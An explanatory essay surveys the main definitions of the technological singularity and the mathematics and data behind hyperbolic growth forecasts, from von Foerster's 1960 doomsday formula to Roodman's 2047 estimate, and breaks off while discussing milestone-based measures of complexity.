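# The technological singularity: what it means, and whether it is past, present or still to come

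## What does "the technological singularity" mean?

The technological singularity is a point or period at which technological change breaks with all earlier human experience. Most writers who use the term expect the break to come from superintelligence, a mind or system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Many also expect superintelligence to arrive through recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves its own ability to make further improvements. The term does not strictly require either idea, and its first known use involved neither.

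Writers disagree about what the singularity is, and so they disagree about its date. Some place it decades ahead, some say it has already begun, and a few place it in the past. Much of this disagreement is about words. Two people can accept the same facts about computers and still give different dates, because one means the arrival of a machine smarter than any person and the other means a change in how people live.

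### A remark in an obituary

The word entered discussions of technology through John von Neumann, the Hungarian-born mathematician who helped to found game theory and modern computing. After he died in February 1957, his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam wrote a long memoir of him, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958). In it, Ulam recalled a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology and changes in the mode of human life". He wrote that these seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs in their familiar form could not continue.

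Ulam's account is a one-sentence paraphrase from memory. He did not make clear which of the two men chose the word "singularity", and he wrote only of the appearance of approaching one, which is a weaker claim than a forecast. Just before that sentence, he reported von Neumann's worry that humanity might lose interest in science and turn to entirely different things, but he did not mention intelligent machines.

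### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The British statistician I. J. Good (1965) proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of these activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. People would then never need to invent anything again, provided that the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge later quoted this argument at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993).

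Good thought that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, which seems too strong. His premises show that the machine can design better machines than people can, but not that each generation improves enough on the last to produce another. If improvements get harder to find faster than the designers get better at finding them, the process will slow and stop. His definition of an ultraintelligent machine is also stricter than the argument requires, because a machine that excelled at designing machines but was very bad at law or poetry would set off the same process. So one could date either the ultraintelligent machine or the explosion, and the explosion might well start first.

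An intelligence explosion might also start slowly. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip technology or chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays (training a new model) and the chip production loop the longest (building new factories). An explosion that depended on new factories would presumably be much slower, at least in its first years.

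Vinge attached the word "singularity" to this idea. Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* as his first attempt at it in print, but most later writers start from his 1993 essay. In that essay he argued that technology would soon create entities with greater than human intelligence and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He named four routes, not all of which require AI: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain.

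Vinge argues for a break by analogy with evolution. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection works. Humans solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can run "what if" simulations in their heads. Minds that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would be as different from humans as humans are from other animals. At that point, Vinge wrote, "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

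Vinge noted that von Neumann seemed to have had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and thought that without it there would only be a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed. Later in the same essay, however, he called the "intellectual runaway" the essence. A mind somewhat cleverer than any human could exist for years before the runaway began, in which case people would date the singularity differently depending on which definition they used.

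Vinge called a human-like mind that merely runs faster "weakly" superhuman, and reserved "strong superhumanity" for a mind that differs in kind. For example, a dog's mind running at very high speed might get through a thousand years of thought without reaching one human insight. He believed that most speculation concerned the weak form, but that the strong form was the better guide to what would follow the singularity.

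Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, shifted the emphasis from minds to the pace of change. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, defined the singularity as a "future period" in which technological change is so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. His account includes superintelligence, since he expected nonbiological intelligence to exceed unaided human intelligence by an enormous factor before 2100. But he expected people to merge with it and regarded the resulting world as still human, whereas in Vinge's account the human era ends.

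Kurzweil held that the rate of progress doubles every decade, and calculated that the twenty-first century would therefore see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He placed the explosive part of the trend shortly after the "knee of the curve", where exponential growth becomes noticeable. But an exponential curve has no knee. Its doubling time is constant, so every stretch has the same shape once the vertical axis is rescaled, and the position of the visible bend depends on the chart's scale. If growth really is exponential, we can't get a date for the singularity from the curve alone. The date has to come from a judgement that human life has changed irreversibly, and people will make that judgement at different times.

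### Yudkowsky's three schools

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and its risks, complained in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007) that people were mixing up these ideas. He sorted them into three schools of thought, each with a core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

He put Kurzweil in the accelerating change school. Its core claim is that technological change speeds up further change, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong claim is that change also follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a new technology will arrive.

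According to Vinge's event horizon school, human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far, and once technology improves on human intelligence, the future will differ in kind from anything before it. In the strong version, that future is absolutely unpredictable, because predicting what a smarter mind will do takes a mind at least as smart. In the same way, nobody can predict the moves of Deep Blue (the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997) without playing chess at its level.

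Good and Yudkowsky himself belong to the intelligence explosion school. Its core claim is that smarter minds are better at making minds smarter, which creates a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that this loop escalates rapidly, like a nuclear chain reaction gone critical, and produces superintelligence before it hits physical limits.

The fission comparison has a simple mathematical core. Suppose that each improvement leads, on average, to $k$ further improvements of similar size. One initial improvement then produces a total of

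$$1 + k + k^2 + k^3 + \dots$$

If $k$ is below 1, this sum is finite and equals $1/(1-k)$. At $k = 0.9$, the first improvement leads to ten in total, counting itself, and then the process dies out. At $k = 1.1$, the process never dies out by itself, and the fiftieth round alone produces about 117 improvements. A modest difference in $k$ can therefore determine whether improvement stops or keeps accelerating from round to round. But $k$ doesn't specify how long a round takes. The totals are the same whether each round takes a day or three years, so a value of $k$ above 1 doesn't by itself imply sudden change.

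Yudkowsky's main point is that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone might extend Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to forecast the year 2099. Such a forecast is impossible if the strong event horizon claim is true. It is possible but wrong if the strong intelligence explosion claim is true, because progress would depart from the old curve once machines rather than human brains set its speed. The event horizon and intelligence explosion claims are also in tension, since "it will rise rapidly to superintelligence" is a prediction about what smarter-than-human minds will do.

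Yudkowsky credited Vinge with coining the word and took the event horizon to be its original meaning. Ulam's memoir is 25 years older than the *Omni* piece, so the credit holds only for the modern use. Yudkowsky also rejected a definition from an old FAQ by the Extropians, a group of technological optimists, who defined the singularity as an inflection point, when technological development is fastest, just before it begins to slow. He objected that they gave no argument for it. That is fair, but anybody could check this definition given an agreed measure of development, which isn't true of most rival definitions. Oddly, it also means that nobody could be sure of having passed the singularity until growth had slowed.

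### Eden's three components

Amnon Eden, a computer scientist, co-edited a 2013 volume of essays for and against the singularity. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) concluded that all careful accounts of a singularity occurring by the middle of this century combine acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence.

Acceleration means growth in some quantity, which may be intelligence, computation per dollar, economic output or the energy that flows through each gram of a system, depending on the account. Discontinuity means a turning point in human history. Superintelligence here means minds so far beyond ours that IQ scores lose their meaning. Eden also found that "singularity" covers two very different scenarios. In one, artificial minds overtake humanity and may threaten its existence. In the other, people amplify their own intelligence and overcome disease and ageing. He blamed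 much of the confusion in public debate on mixing up the two.

The formula fits Good and Vinge well but fits Ulam's sentence badly, because that contains acceleration and discontinuity but no superintelligence. It also fits Kurzweil awkwardly, because he wrote that growth rates will stay finite and will only "appear to rupture the fabric of human history", and then only from the perspective of people without enhancements. The restriction to accounts of a singularity by mid-century excludes anyone who thinks that the singularity happened long ago. Eden's own definition had also changed. A footnote explains that the 2013 version omitted superintelligence because the editors took it to be implied.

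Definitions that drop that component give the term very different meanings. *Machine Learning Futures 6* (2016), a blog essay by a machine-learning researcher, counts any technology that moves beyond human capabilities through self-improvement. Its example is machine tools, which engineers long ago used to make other tools more precisely than any hand could, without giving anyone reason to be afraid. On this reading, technological singularities are fairly ordinary. At the other extreme, *The Advent of Technological Singularity* (Lara, Lizcano and colleagues, 2019) equates the singularity with achieving a general artificial intelligence that surpasses human intelligence, whatever the pace of change.

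The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence but not discontinuity. He sees no reason to think the coming step more important than earlier steps towards complex systems. Eden saw a powerful counterargument in his work. If Chaisson is right, the coming step will be the next stage in a very long history, and "singularity" is the wrong word for it.

### An event or a process

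Someone can think the singularity is a gradual process rather than an event without sharing Chaisson's cosmic perspective. Eden found accounts in which it lasts anywhere from a few hours to several decades. Kurzweil's word "period" suggests the longer end of that range, and in 2005 he wrote that the transition was in its early stages. Self-improvement doesn't have to be abrupt either. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, for instance, thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely but still predicts a slow takeoff.

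The process view treats the singularity as a period with a beginning and an end, like the Industrial Revolution, rather than a single day. Historians may disagree by decades about when it began and ended. This is a sensible way to think about large changes, but almost any year in an age of growth could count as "the early stages". The claim that the process has begun is therefore very hard to refute unless whoever makes it names in advance a measurement that would mark the beginning.

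### Infinity and the horizon

The word "singularity" carries two borrowed images, and people confuse them easily because a black hole contains both.

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally. For example, $1/x$ grows without limit as $x$ shrinks towards zero, and it has no value at zero. The technological counterpart is a growth curve that reaches infinity at a particular date, which only some growth formulas do. The equations of general relativity likewise give infinite density at the centre of a black hole, and physicists commonly take this as a sign that the equations fail there.

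The event horizon of a black hole is a boundary around the centre. Nothing that crosses it can get out, not even light, so an outside observer cannot see what happens inside. Density does not become infinite at the horizon. The technological counterpart is a prediction horizon, a point in time beyond which observers cannot foresee events.

Accounts of the word's origin differ. Eden held that it comes from black holes and not from mathematics. The Kurzweil Library's *What is the Singularity?* (2001) traces Vinge's use to the mathematical idea of a point where existing models no longer hold, and gives the black hole as one example. For Ulam, at least, mathematics seems a much more likely source. Physicists did not commonly use the name "black hole" in 1958, and "essential singularity" is a mathematical term for a point where a function has no limit, not even an infinite one. For example, $e^{1/z}$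 has an essential singularity at $z = 0$, because it comes arbitrarily close to every possible value within any distance of that point, however small.

On the next page of the memoir, Ulam also says that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his forecasts through "a sort of analytic continuation". In mathematics, this method extends a function beyond the region where its values are known, but the extension cannot include an essential singularity. Ulam may not have meant the term so exactly, but if he did, the original remark was about the failure of extrapolation, not infinity.

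A weakness of the horizon image is that a prediction horizon moves with the observer. People in 2030 will be able to foresee more of the 2030s than Vinge could in 1993. The horizon marks a particular date in history only if the span over which forecasts work keeps shrinking as the years pass.

### Szabo's objections

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for early designs of digital money, considers the singularity an incoherent and basically religious idea. But he concedes more than many critics do, writing that computers have helped to improve computers since the first compilers and circuit-design programs, and that such growth may look exponential or even faster for a time.

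His central objection comes from physics. Computation needs particles, and only a finite number are within reach. Even if a civilisation spread at the speed of light, the volume it could reach would grow only with the cube of time, and exponential growth eventually exceeds cubic growth. So growth that looks exponential must at some point slow into something like a logistic curve, an S-shape that levels off.

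Szabo's argument rules out a literal infinity, unless physics turns out to be very different from what physicists now believe. But most of the definitions don't involve infinity. Kurzweil says that growth rates stay finite, Good requires only a machine that far surpasses people, and Yudkowsky's chain reaction is supposed to reach superintelligence before it meets physical limits. A defender can accept Szabo's ceiling and ask how high it is. The physicist Seth Lloyd has calculated upper bounds on computation many orders of magnitude above what any existing machine can do.

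Lloyd's bounds do not guarantee that growth will continue that far, however. Growth can slow for economic or engineering reasons long before it reaches physical limits. Vinge himself described such an outcome, in which hardware levels off because nobody can automate the complex design work, and no runaway ever occurs.

Szabo's other main objection is that unpredictability is common. If a singularity is a point past which nobody can predict, then the stock market and the weather are always in one. Unforeseen qualitative changes aren't new either. Szabo asks how many people in the 1440s envisioned life in a society where most people could read.

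A defender can distinguish ignorance of details from the loss of a whole model. No forecaster knows the temperature in London on a given day next year, but any forecaster can give a range that will nearly always be right. Investors know roughly how widely share prices swing. The claim is that superintelligence would make even such ranges impossible to give, so that nobody could say whether there would still be people, let alone how they would live. This seems a good answer for the weather and the stock market, but a weaker one for the spread of literacy. It does not show that the future would be *absolutely* unpredictable, since a weak chess player who cannot guess Deep Blue's next move can predict with great confidence who will win. Vinge did not keep to the strict version himself. After announcing that models must be discarded, he discussed what the post-human era might hold, from human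 extinction to niches for machines of about human ability.

Szabo also doubts that general intelligence exists at all. Modern economies depend on specialisation, and machines have taken over arithmetic, logic, accounting and typesetting one at a time, so he expected specialised machines to beat any general one in the market. Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon (2012) define intelligence without using the human mind as a yardstick, as an agent's capacity to steer the world towards its preferences across many domains while using resources efficiently. Under this definition, observation can settle whether a single system can have much of that capacity. Szabo wrote before today's general-purpose language models existed. One such model can translate, write programs and prove theorems, which counts against his forecast but doesn't affect the argument from physics.

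He also objects, fairly, to the name. If the singularity is a period, it isn't a singularity in the mathematical sense, and a different word would have prevented a lot of argument.

### What would date the singularity

Each definition calls for a different observation, and some of them for more than one.

| Definition | Observation that would date it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann's remark, as Ulam reported it | Human affairs can no longer continue in the forms that people knew | |
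| Good: ultraintelligent machine | One machine far surpasses every person in all intellectual activities | |
| Good: intelligence explosion | Machines design better machines, generation after generation, and leave human intelligence far behind | |
| Vinge: superhuman intelligence | An entity with greater than human intelligence exists, by any of the four routes | |
| Vinge: intellectual runaway | Superhuman minds drive progress and create still more intelligent minds at shrinking intervals | |
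| Kurzweil: period of rapid change | Technological change has transformed human life irreversibly, and its pace looks vertical to people without enhancements | |
| Accelerating change, in Yudkowsky's scheme | No single observation; a growth curve crosses a threshold that a forecaster named in advance | |
| Event horizon, in Yudkowsky's scheme | Forecasts fail even as to the range of outcomes, over ever shorter spans | |
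| Inflection point, from the Extropians | The rate of technological development peaks and then falls | |
| Eden: three components | Acceleration, a break in human history and superintelligence are all present | |
| Gradual process | For the beginning, growth departs lastingly from its earlier trend; for the end, it settles into a new one | |
| Self-improving technology, in *Machine Learning Futures 6* | Tools that other tools have made outperform anything that people make by hand | |

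## Can growth run to infinity by a fixed date?

A hyperbolic curve reaches infinity on a date that can be calculated from its starting point, so it can give a date for the singularity, which an exponential curve cannot. Since 1960, several researchers have fitted hyperbolic curves to the history of the human population and the world economy. Their dates run from 2026 to 2078, and the earliest has now passed.

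### Why some curves have a final date

One equation covers both kinds of growth. Let $x$ be the quantity that grows, for instance the number of people in the world, and suppose that

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = a\,x^{1+b}$$

where $a$ is a positive constant. Dividing both sides by $x$ gives the growth rate, $a\,x^{b}$. The exponent $b$ therefore determines whether a larger population grows faster, in percentage terms, than a smaller one.

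If $b = 0$, the growth rate is $a$ at every size, and the solution is the exponential $x = x_0 e^{at}$. Every doubling takes the same time, about 35 years at a growth rate of 2% a year. Reaching infinity would take infinitely many doublings, so $x$ is still finite at any fixed date.

If $b$ is positive, we can collect the $x$ terms on one side and integrate from the starting value $x_0$ at time zero:

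$$\frac{x_0^{-b} - x^{-b}}{b} = a\,t \quad\Longrightarrow\quad x(t) = \frac{x_0}{\left(1 - a\,b\,x_0^{b}\,t\right)^{1/b}}$$

The bracket in the denominator starts at 1 and falls steadily. It reaches zero, and $x$ becomes infinite, at

$$t^* = \frac{1}{a\,b\,x_0^{b}}$$

The term $a\,x_0^{b}$ is the growth rate at the start. If we call it $g$, then $t^* = 1/(b\,g)$. A population that starts out growing at 2% a year would reach infinity in 50 years if $b = 1$, 100 years if $b = 0.5$, and 5,000 years if $b = 0.01$. So any positive $b$ produces a date, but the date is very sensitive to $b$.

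A quantity can grow to infinity by a fixed date if each doubling takes half as long as the one before, because infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite time. Scott Alexander's 2019 Slate Star Codex post *1960* gives a simple example. A world of 100 million people in AD 1 takes 1,000 years to double its population, and the doubling time halves after that. The population is 200 million in 1000, 400 million in 1500, 800 million in 1750 and 1.6 billion in 1875. If the pattern continues forever, the intervals of 1,000, 500, 250, 125 years and so on add up to 2,000 years, so the population becomes infinite around the year 2000.

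A negative $b$ gives growth that slows in percentage terms and never becomes infinite. Szabo's cubic limit, for example, corresponds to $b = -1/3$.

### The doomsday formula

In *Doomsday* (1960), the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Mora and Amiot applied this mathematics to the human population. They accepted that crowding slows the growth of most species, whose populations then follow a logistic curve. But they argued that people can form coalitions because they can communicate. In game theory terms, a well-connected humanity acts as one player against nature, and a bigger coalition might play better. The growth rate would then rise with the population.

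To test this, they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, leaving out any that seemed to copy another. A least-squares fit gave

$$N = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}$$

where $t$ is the year. The exponent 0.99 is $1/b$, so $b$ is about 1.01 and the growth rate was almost exactly proportional to the number of people. The formula typically missed the estimates by about 7%.

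The decimal .87 falls in mid-November, and the paper's full title names Friday, 13 November, which was von Foerster's birthday, as *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) points out. The fit had a margin of 5.5 years either way, so the exact day was a joke. He and his colleagues did not expect an infinite number of people, though *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) notes that they are commonly misread that way. They wanted a "peoplo-stat", a form of population control that would cut the birth rate by about half. Without it, they wrote, our great-great-grandchildren "will be squeezed to death" rather than starve.

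The day passed and the prediction failed. UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) makes the common mistake of describing the model as exponential. An exponential model could not have produced a date, because exponential growth never reaches infinity in finite time.

### When the population left the curve

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) tabulates the actual population up to 1990. The two later figures below are rounded United Nations estimates.

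| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth that the formula requires (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 14 |

For three decades after the paper appeared, its apparently absurd formula underestimated the world's population. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that the formula was more accurate in the 1970s and 1980s than many demographers' projections. By 2020 its estimate was more than three times the actual population.

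Writers disagree about when the population left the curve. Alexander says 1961, *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) says the divergence became evident in the late 1970s, and IBTimes UK says 1993. All three dates are roughly right, because they mark different events. The actual growth rate stopped rising in the 1960s, at about 2% a year. The rate the formula requires kept rising and overtook the actual rate during the 1970s. But by then the population was well above the curve, which didn't catch up until about 1993.

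The formula also had to fail for biological reasons. It requires the population to double in about half the time left before the final date. From about May 2025, that meant doubling in less than nine months, shorter than a pregnancy. The demographer Dalkhat Ediev similarly argues in News.at's *Weltuntergang am 13.11.2026* that limits on the number of children a woman can have would always have stopped hyperbolic growth eventually. He thinks the formula fits the period from 1600 to the middle of the twentieth century exceptionally well, but attributes the growth of recent centuries mainly to falling mortality, especially among children. Once child mortality is low, it can't fall enough to keep speeding up growth.

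### More people, more ideas, more people

Von Foerster and his colleagues offered a formula and a loose explanation involving coalitions. The economist Kremer derived the same kind of growth from two explicit assumptions.

His starting point is that people can share an idea without using it up. Inventing a better plough costs the same whether a thousand farmers adopt it or a million. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people will produce twice as many inventions, and everybody can use all of them. Kremer therefore assumed that the level of technology, $A$, grows at a rate proportional to the population $p$:

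$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = g\,p$$

Here $g$ stands for research productivity per person.

The other assumption comes from Malthus. People have more children whenever income per head rises above subsistence, until the extra mouths bring it back down. With a fixed amount of land, output is $A\,p^{\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is less than 1 because additional workers add less and less. Income per head is then $A\,p^{\alpha-1}$. If this always returns to the subsistence level, $p$ must grow $1/(1-\alpha)$ times as fast as $A$, so

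$$\frac{1}{p}\frac{dp}{dt} = \frac{g}{1-\alpha}\,p$$

This is the earlier equation with $b = 1$. Kremer thought one-third was a generous estimate for $1-\alpha$, the share of output that goes to land. If the share is one-third, a 1% improvement in technology supports 3% more people.

The result doesn't depend on $b$ being exactly 1. If each invention adds a fixed amount to technology rather than a fixed percentage, progress gets relatively harder as technology advances. The population's percentage growth rate is then proportional to roughly $p^{2/3}$. The population grows more slowly, but it still reaches infinity in a finite time.

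Kremer's table does show the acceleration. Population growth was about 0.03% a year in 5000 BC, 0.06% in AD 1, 0.6% in 1800 and 2% in the 1960s. He also compared societies that had no technological contact with one another and found that those with larger initial populations had faster growth in technology and population. I find this comparison more persuasive than the long-run population curve, because it tests the proposed cause and not just the shape of the curve.

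The loop failed at the step where better technology leads to more people. In the simple model, population adjusts instantly to better technology. Real populations need time to grow, so when technology advances quickly enough, people get richer, and rich people turned out to have fewer children than they could support. Kremer built this into a fuller version of his model, in which rising incomes eventually lower population growth. That makes the theory consistent with the data, but he published it more than twenty years after the growth rate had peaked, so it didn't predict the slowdown.

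The global birth rate is now slightly below half its 1960 level, according to IBTimes UK. That is about the cut von Foerster and his colleagues asked for. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) cites a United Nations projection that the population will peak at 10.3 billion in 2084. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* refits the hyperbola, moves the date at which it reaches infinity to 2030, and predicts that the population will instead peak that year. That seems much too early, since the world still adds around 70 million people a year.

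### Was the singularity cancelled in 1960?

Alexander drew a larger conclusion from the end of hyperbolic population growth, which he put in the title of his post, "1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled". He credits most of the good ideas in the post to Paul Christiano. His main graph shows how long the world economy took to double at each point in history. On logarithmic axes, the doubling times fall along a nearly straight line that heads for zero early in the twenty-first century, but they stop falling around 1960.

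He explains this with Kremer's loop. Economic growth depends on new technology, which depends on people to invent it, and population growth stopped accelerating. Machines replaced some of the missing workers, but they couldn't invent new technology. Before that, more money meant more food, more people and so more researchers. Alexander thinks rich societies no longer have an equally reliable way to turn money into researchers. AI systems that do research could provide one, in which case hyperbolic growth might resume.

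Alexander's argument seems right about population and plausible about the economy, but he overstates how steady the trend was. He says an ancient Egyptian or a Roman with modern methods would also have predicted the early twenty-first century, give or take a century or two. The date looks fixed mainly to people who live close to it. Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted their date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

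"Cancelled" also applies only to a singularity defined as runaway growth of the whole economy. A falling birth rate does not prevent Good's intelligence explosion.

### Later fits: 2052 and 2047

*Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) extended the method from population to economic and financial data. It used United Nations population figures and J. Bradford DeLong's estimates of world output, both from year 0 to 1998, along with stock indices such as the Dow Jones from 1790. All grew faster than exponentially.

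Johansen and Sornette first fitted a plain hyperbolic curve and let the data determine the date at which growth becomes infinite. This gave 2078 for the population, 2068 for the Dow Jones and 2067 for the S&P index, but they considered such fits unreliable because the data fluctuate widely around the curve. When they fixed the date at 2030, 2040 or 2050, all three curves captured the recent acceleration in population. So they added oscillations that get shorter as the final date approaches, and got $2052 \pm 10$ for both the population and the economy.

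I would not put much weight on that margin. Extra terms nearly always improve a fit, and all three dates from the plain fits lie outside the range. The agreement between population and output is also weaker evidence than it appears. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) explains that DeLong built his output series partly from Kremer's population estimates. Two curves that share early data tend to give similar dates.

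David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used economic output alone, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The series starts at \$1.6 billion a year, which assumes 4 million people at a subsistence income of \$400 each, and ends at \$73.6 trillion.

A smooth curve leaves out plagues, wars and lucky inventions, so Roodman added random shocks to the growth equation. A bad century then also lowers the starting point for the next one. He fitted this model to the data and ran it forward thousands of times. The shocks made almost no difference, although he had hoped they would make an infinite value possible rather than certain. Starting from 2019, the model gives a median explosion date of 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and a chance of about 1 in $10^{69}$ that no explosion ever occurs.

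These numbers depend on the model having the right form, and Roodman's own checks suggest that the form is wrong in places. When he fitted the model only to data before a given year and compared its forecasts with what followed, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was near or above the top of the expected range, while all four values since 1990 were low.

The recent shortfall in growth can be estimated using Roodman's value of $b$ for world output, about 0.55. For output to reach infinity 28 years after 2019, the formula $t^* = 1/(b\,g)$ requires growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019. But world output doubled from 2000 to 2019, which is growth of about 3.7% a year (well above the "boring 2%" in Alexander's post). At 3.7%, the formula gives a date of about 2069. If growth stays at that rate, the date moves one year later every year.

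Roodman answers the charge that he is just fitting curves by changing the standard growth model. In economist Robert Solow's version, technology improves at a fixed rate that nothing in the economy affects, so growth settles at a steady rate. If societies can instead invest in technology as they invest in factories, the model tends to explode. Roodman illustrates this with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. In the first generation it invests enough to double everything. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. Investment is now four times as large, so it adds four units to the existing two of each input. This triples every input and raises output ninefold to 36. The next round raises output to 1,764.

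The example shows that hyperbolic growth needs no exotic assumptions, though it does assume that investment in technology keeps paying off.

### Are the early data good enough?

Ben Garfinkel disputes the historical premise in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He accepts that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but finds almost no evidence that this continued an older hyperbolic trend. A single transition from slow to fast growth would explain the evidence at least as well, and a few exponential phases, the pattern proposed by the economist Robin Hanson (2000), might too.

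Garfinkel mainly objects that most of the early numbers are guesses. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in a much older book. He also ran a regression on the population data up to 1700 to see whether the growth rate rose with population. His estimate of $b$ ranged from about $-0.2$ to 0.5. Zero means exponential growth and 0.5 means growth that reaches infinity by a fixed date, so the data are consistent with both.

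The population in AD 1 shows how much depends on one guess. Kremer puts it at 170 million, and Johansen and Sornette at about 300 million. Take Kremer's figures of 4 million for 10,000 BC and 425 million for 1500. With 170 million in the middle, growth speeds up, from about 0.04% a year before AD 1 to 0.06% after it. With 300 million, it slows down, from about 0.04% to 0.02%. (The doomsday formula itself gives only about 95 million.)

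In the comments, Christiano agreed that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use, but thought this removed only one piece of evidence among several. Growth clearly accelerated after 1500, when the data are better, and a series of separate exponentials fits that period badly, even though its extra parameters should make it fit better. He suspected that people take the separate phases seriously mostly because they have heard so much about agricultural and industrial "revolutions".

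Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few centuries would also look like continuous acceleration after 1500. Farming and industrial economies differ in so many ways, from energy sources to education, that he finds a change in the pattern of growth quite believable. He added that the data are poor even after 1500, and that potatoes and maize from the Americas may have given population a one-off boost.

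Roodman also objected, in the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether $b$ equals 1, when any value above 0 produces a singularity. He is right about the mathematics, but Garfinkel's regression doesn't exclude 0 either, so the data are still ambiguous. Roodman conceded that growth may accelerate in episodes, and that all the episodes may be in the past.

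Holden Karnofsky, who uses accelerating growth in his own arguments about AI, calls the fit "reasonable (though ambiguous)" in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*. That seems about right. Growth today is far faster than in the ancient world, but the records can't establish that growth followed a single hyperbola over ten thousand years, so there is little reason to trust any date that depends on one.

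### What an infinite value means

An infinite value shows that the formula must stop working by the final date, but not when it will fail or what will happen instead. The population curve failed decades early because families got smaller, not because of any catastrophe.

The formula usually fails because it leaves something out. Roodman points out that his equations treat innovation as an endless series of infinitely small steps that reach the whole world instantly. Real inventions take time to spread, and any such delay keeps output finite, though it could still become enormous.

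A more complete equation doesn't necessarily avoid infinity, either. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives the doomsday hyperbola by simplifying an equation in which the growth rate is proportional to $e^{Ky}$, where $y$ is the population and $K$ a positive constant. The simplification replaces $e^{Ky}$ with $1 + Ky$, which is accurate only while $Ky$ is small. Near the final date $Ky is large, so the hyperbola is no longer a good approximation there. But $e^{Ky}$ is larger than $1 + Ky$ for any positive population, so the original equation reaches infinity even sooner.

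A quantity can stay finite at a mathematical singularity. Johansen and Sornette give the example $p = e^{tp}$. As $t$ rises to $1/e$, or about 0.37, $p$ rises only to $e$, or about 2.72, but its rate of change becomes infinite. They regard singularities in general as "mathematical idealisations" that signal a coming change of regime, and suggested in 2001 that humanity might already have entered the transition. The slowdown in population growth fits that description, but a "change of regime" could mean almost anything, including stagnation, and most of the definitions of a technological singularity are much more specific.

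Roodman's last simulation shows how different the new regime could be. He added natural resources, which sunlight slowly replenishes and production uses up. The economy still grows slowly for a long time and then takes off, and for most of its history it accelerates like one heading for infinity. But the take-off exhausts the resources, and output collapses. Roodman hopes this is unrealistic, because people in his model can't change their behaviour, while real people can switch to cleaner energy or repair some of the damage.

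## Has complexity grown ever faster since life began?

Several writers trace the acceleration back past human history, to the first cells or even the Big Bang. If they are right, the singularity would be the end of a trend billions of years old, and the slowdown in population growth since the 1960s might be a minor interruption. But researchers have no agreed way to measure complexity over such a long time. They have listed major turning points, calculated how much energy flows through different systems, and compared the genomes of living things. All three methods produce a rising curve, but much of the acceleration comes from how the researchers chose their data.

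### Counting milestones

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil took lists of turning points in the history of the universe, life and technology, and plotted how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one. On logarithmic axes, where each equal step is a tenfold increase, the points lie close to a straight line. The gaps shrink from billions of years between the earliest events to decades between the latest.

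Some of these data came from Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who drew nearly the opposite conclusion from them. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, revisits a list of 28 milestones that he published in 2002. He built the list by merging thirteen others, one of them by the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer, into clusters of events from the Big Bang to the Internet. Each date is the average for a cluster, so some are off. For example, the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs is dated to 55 million years ago, about 11 million years too late.

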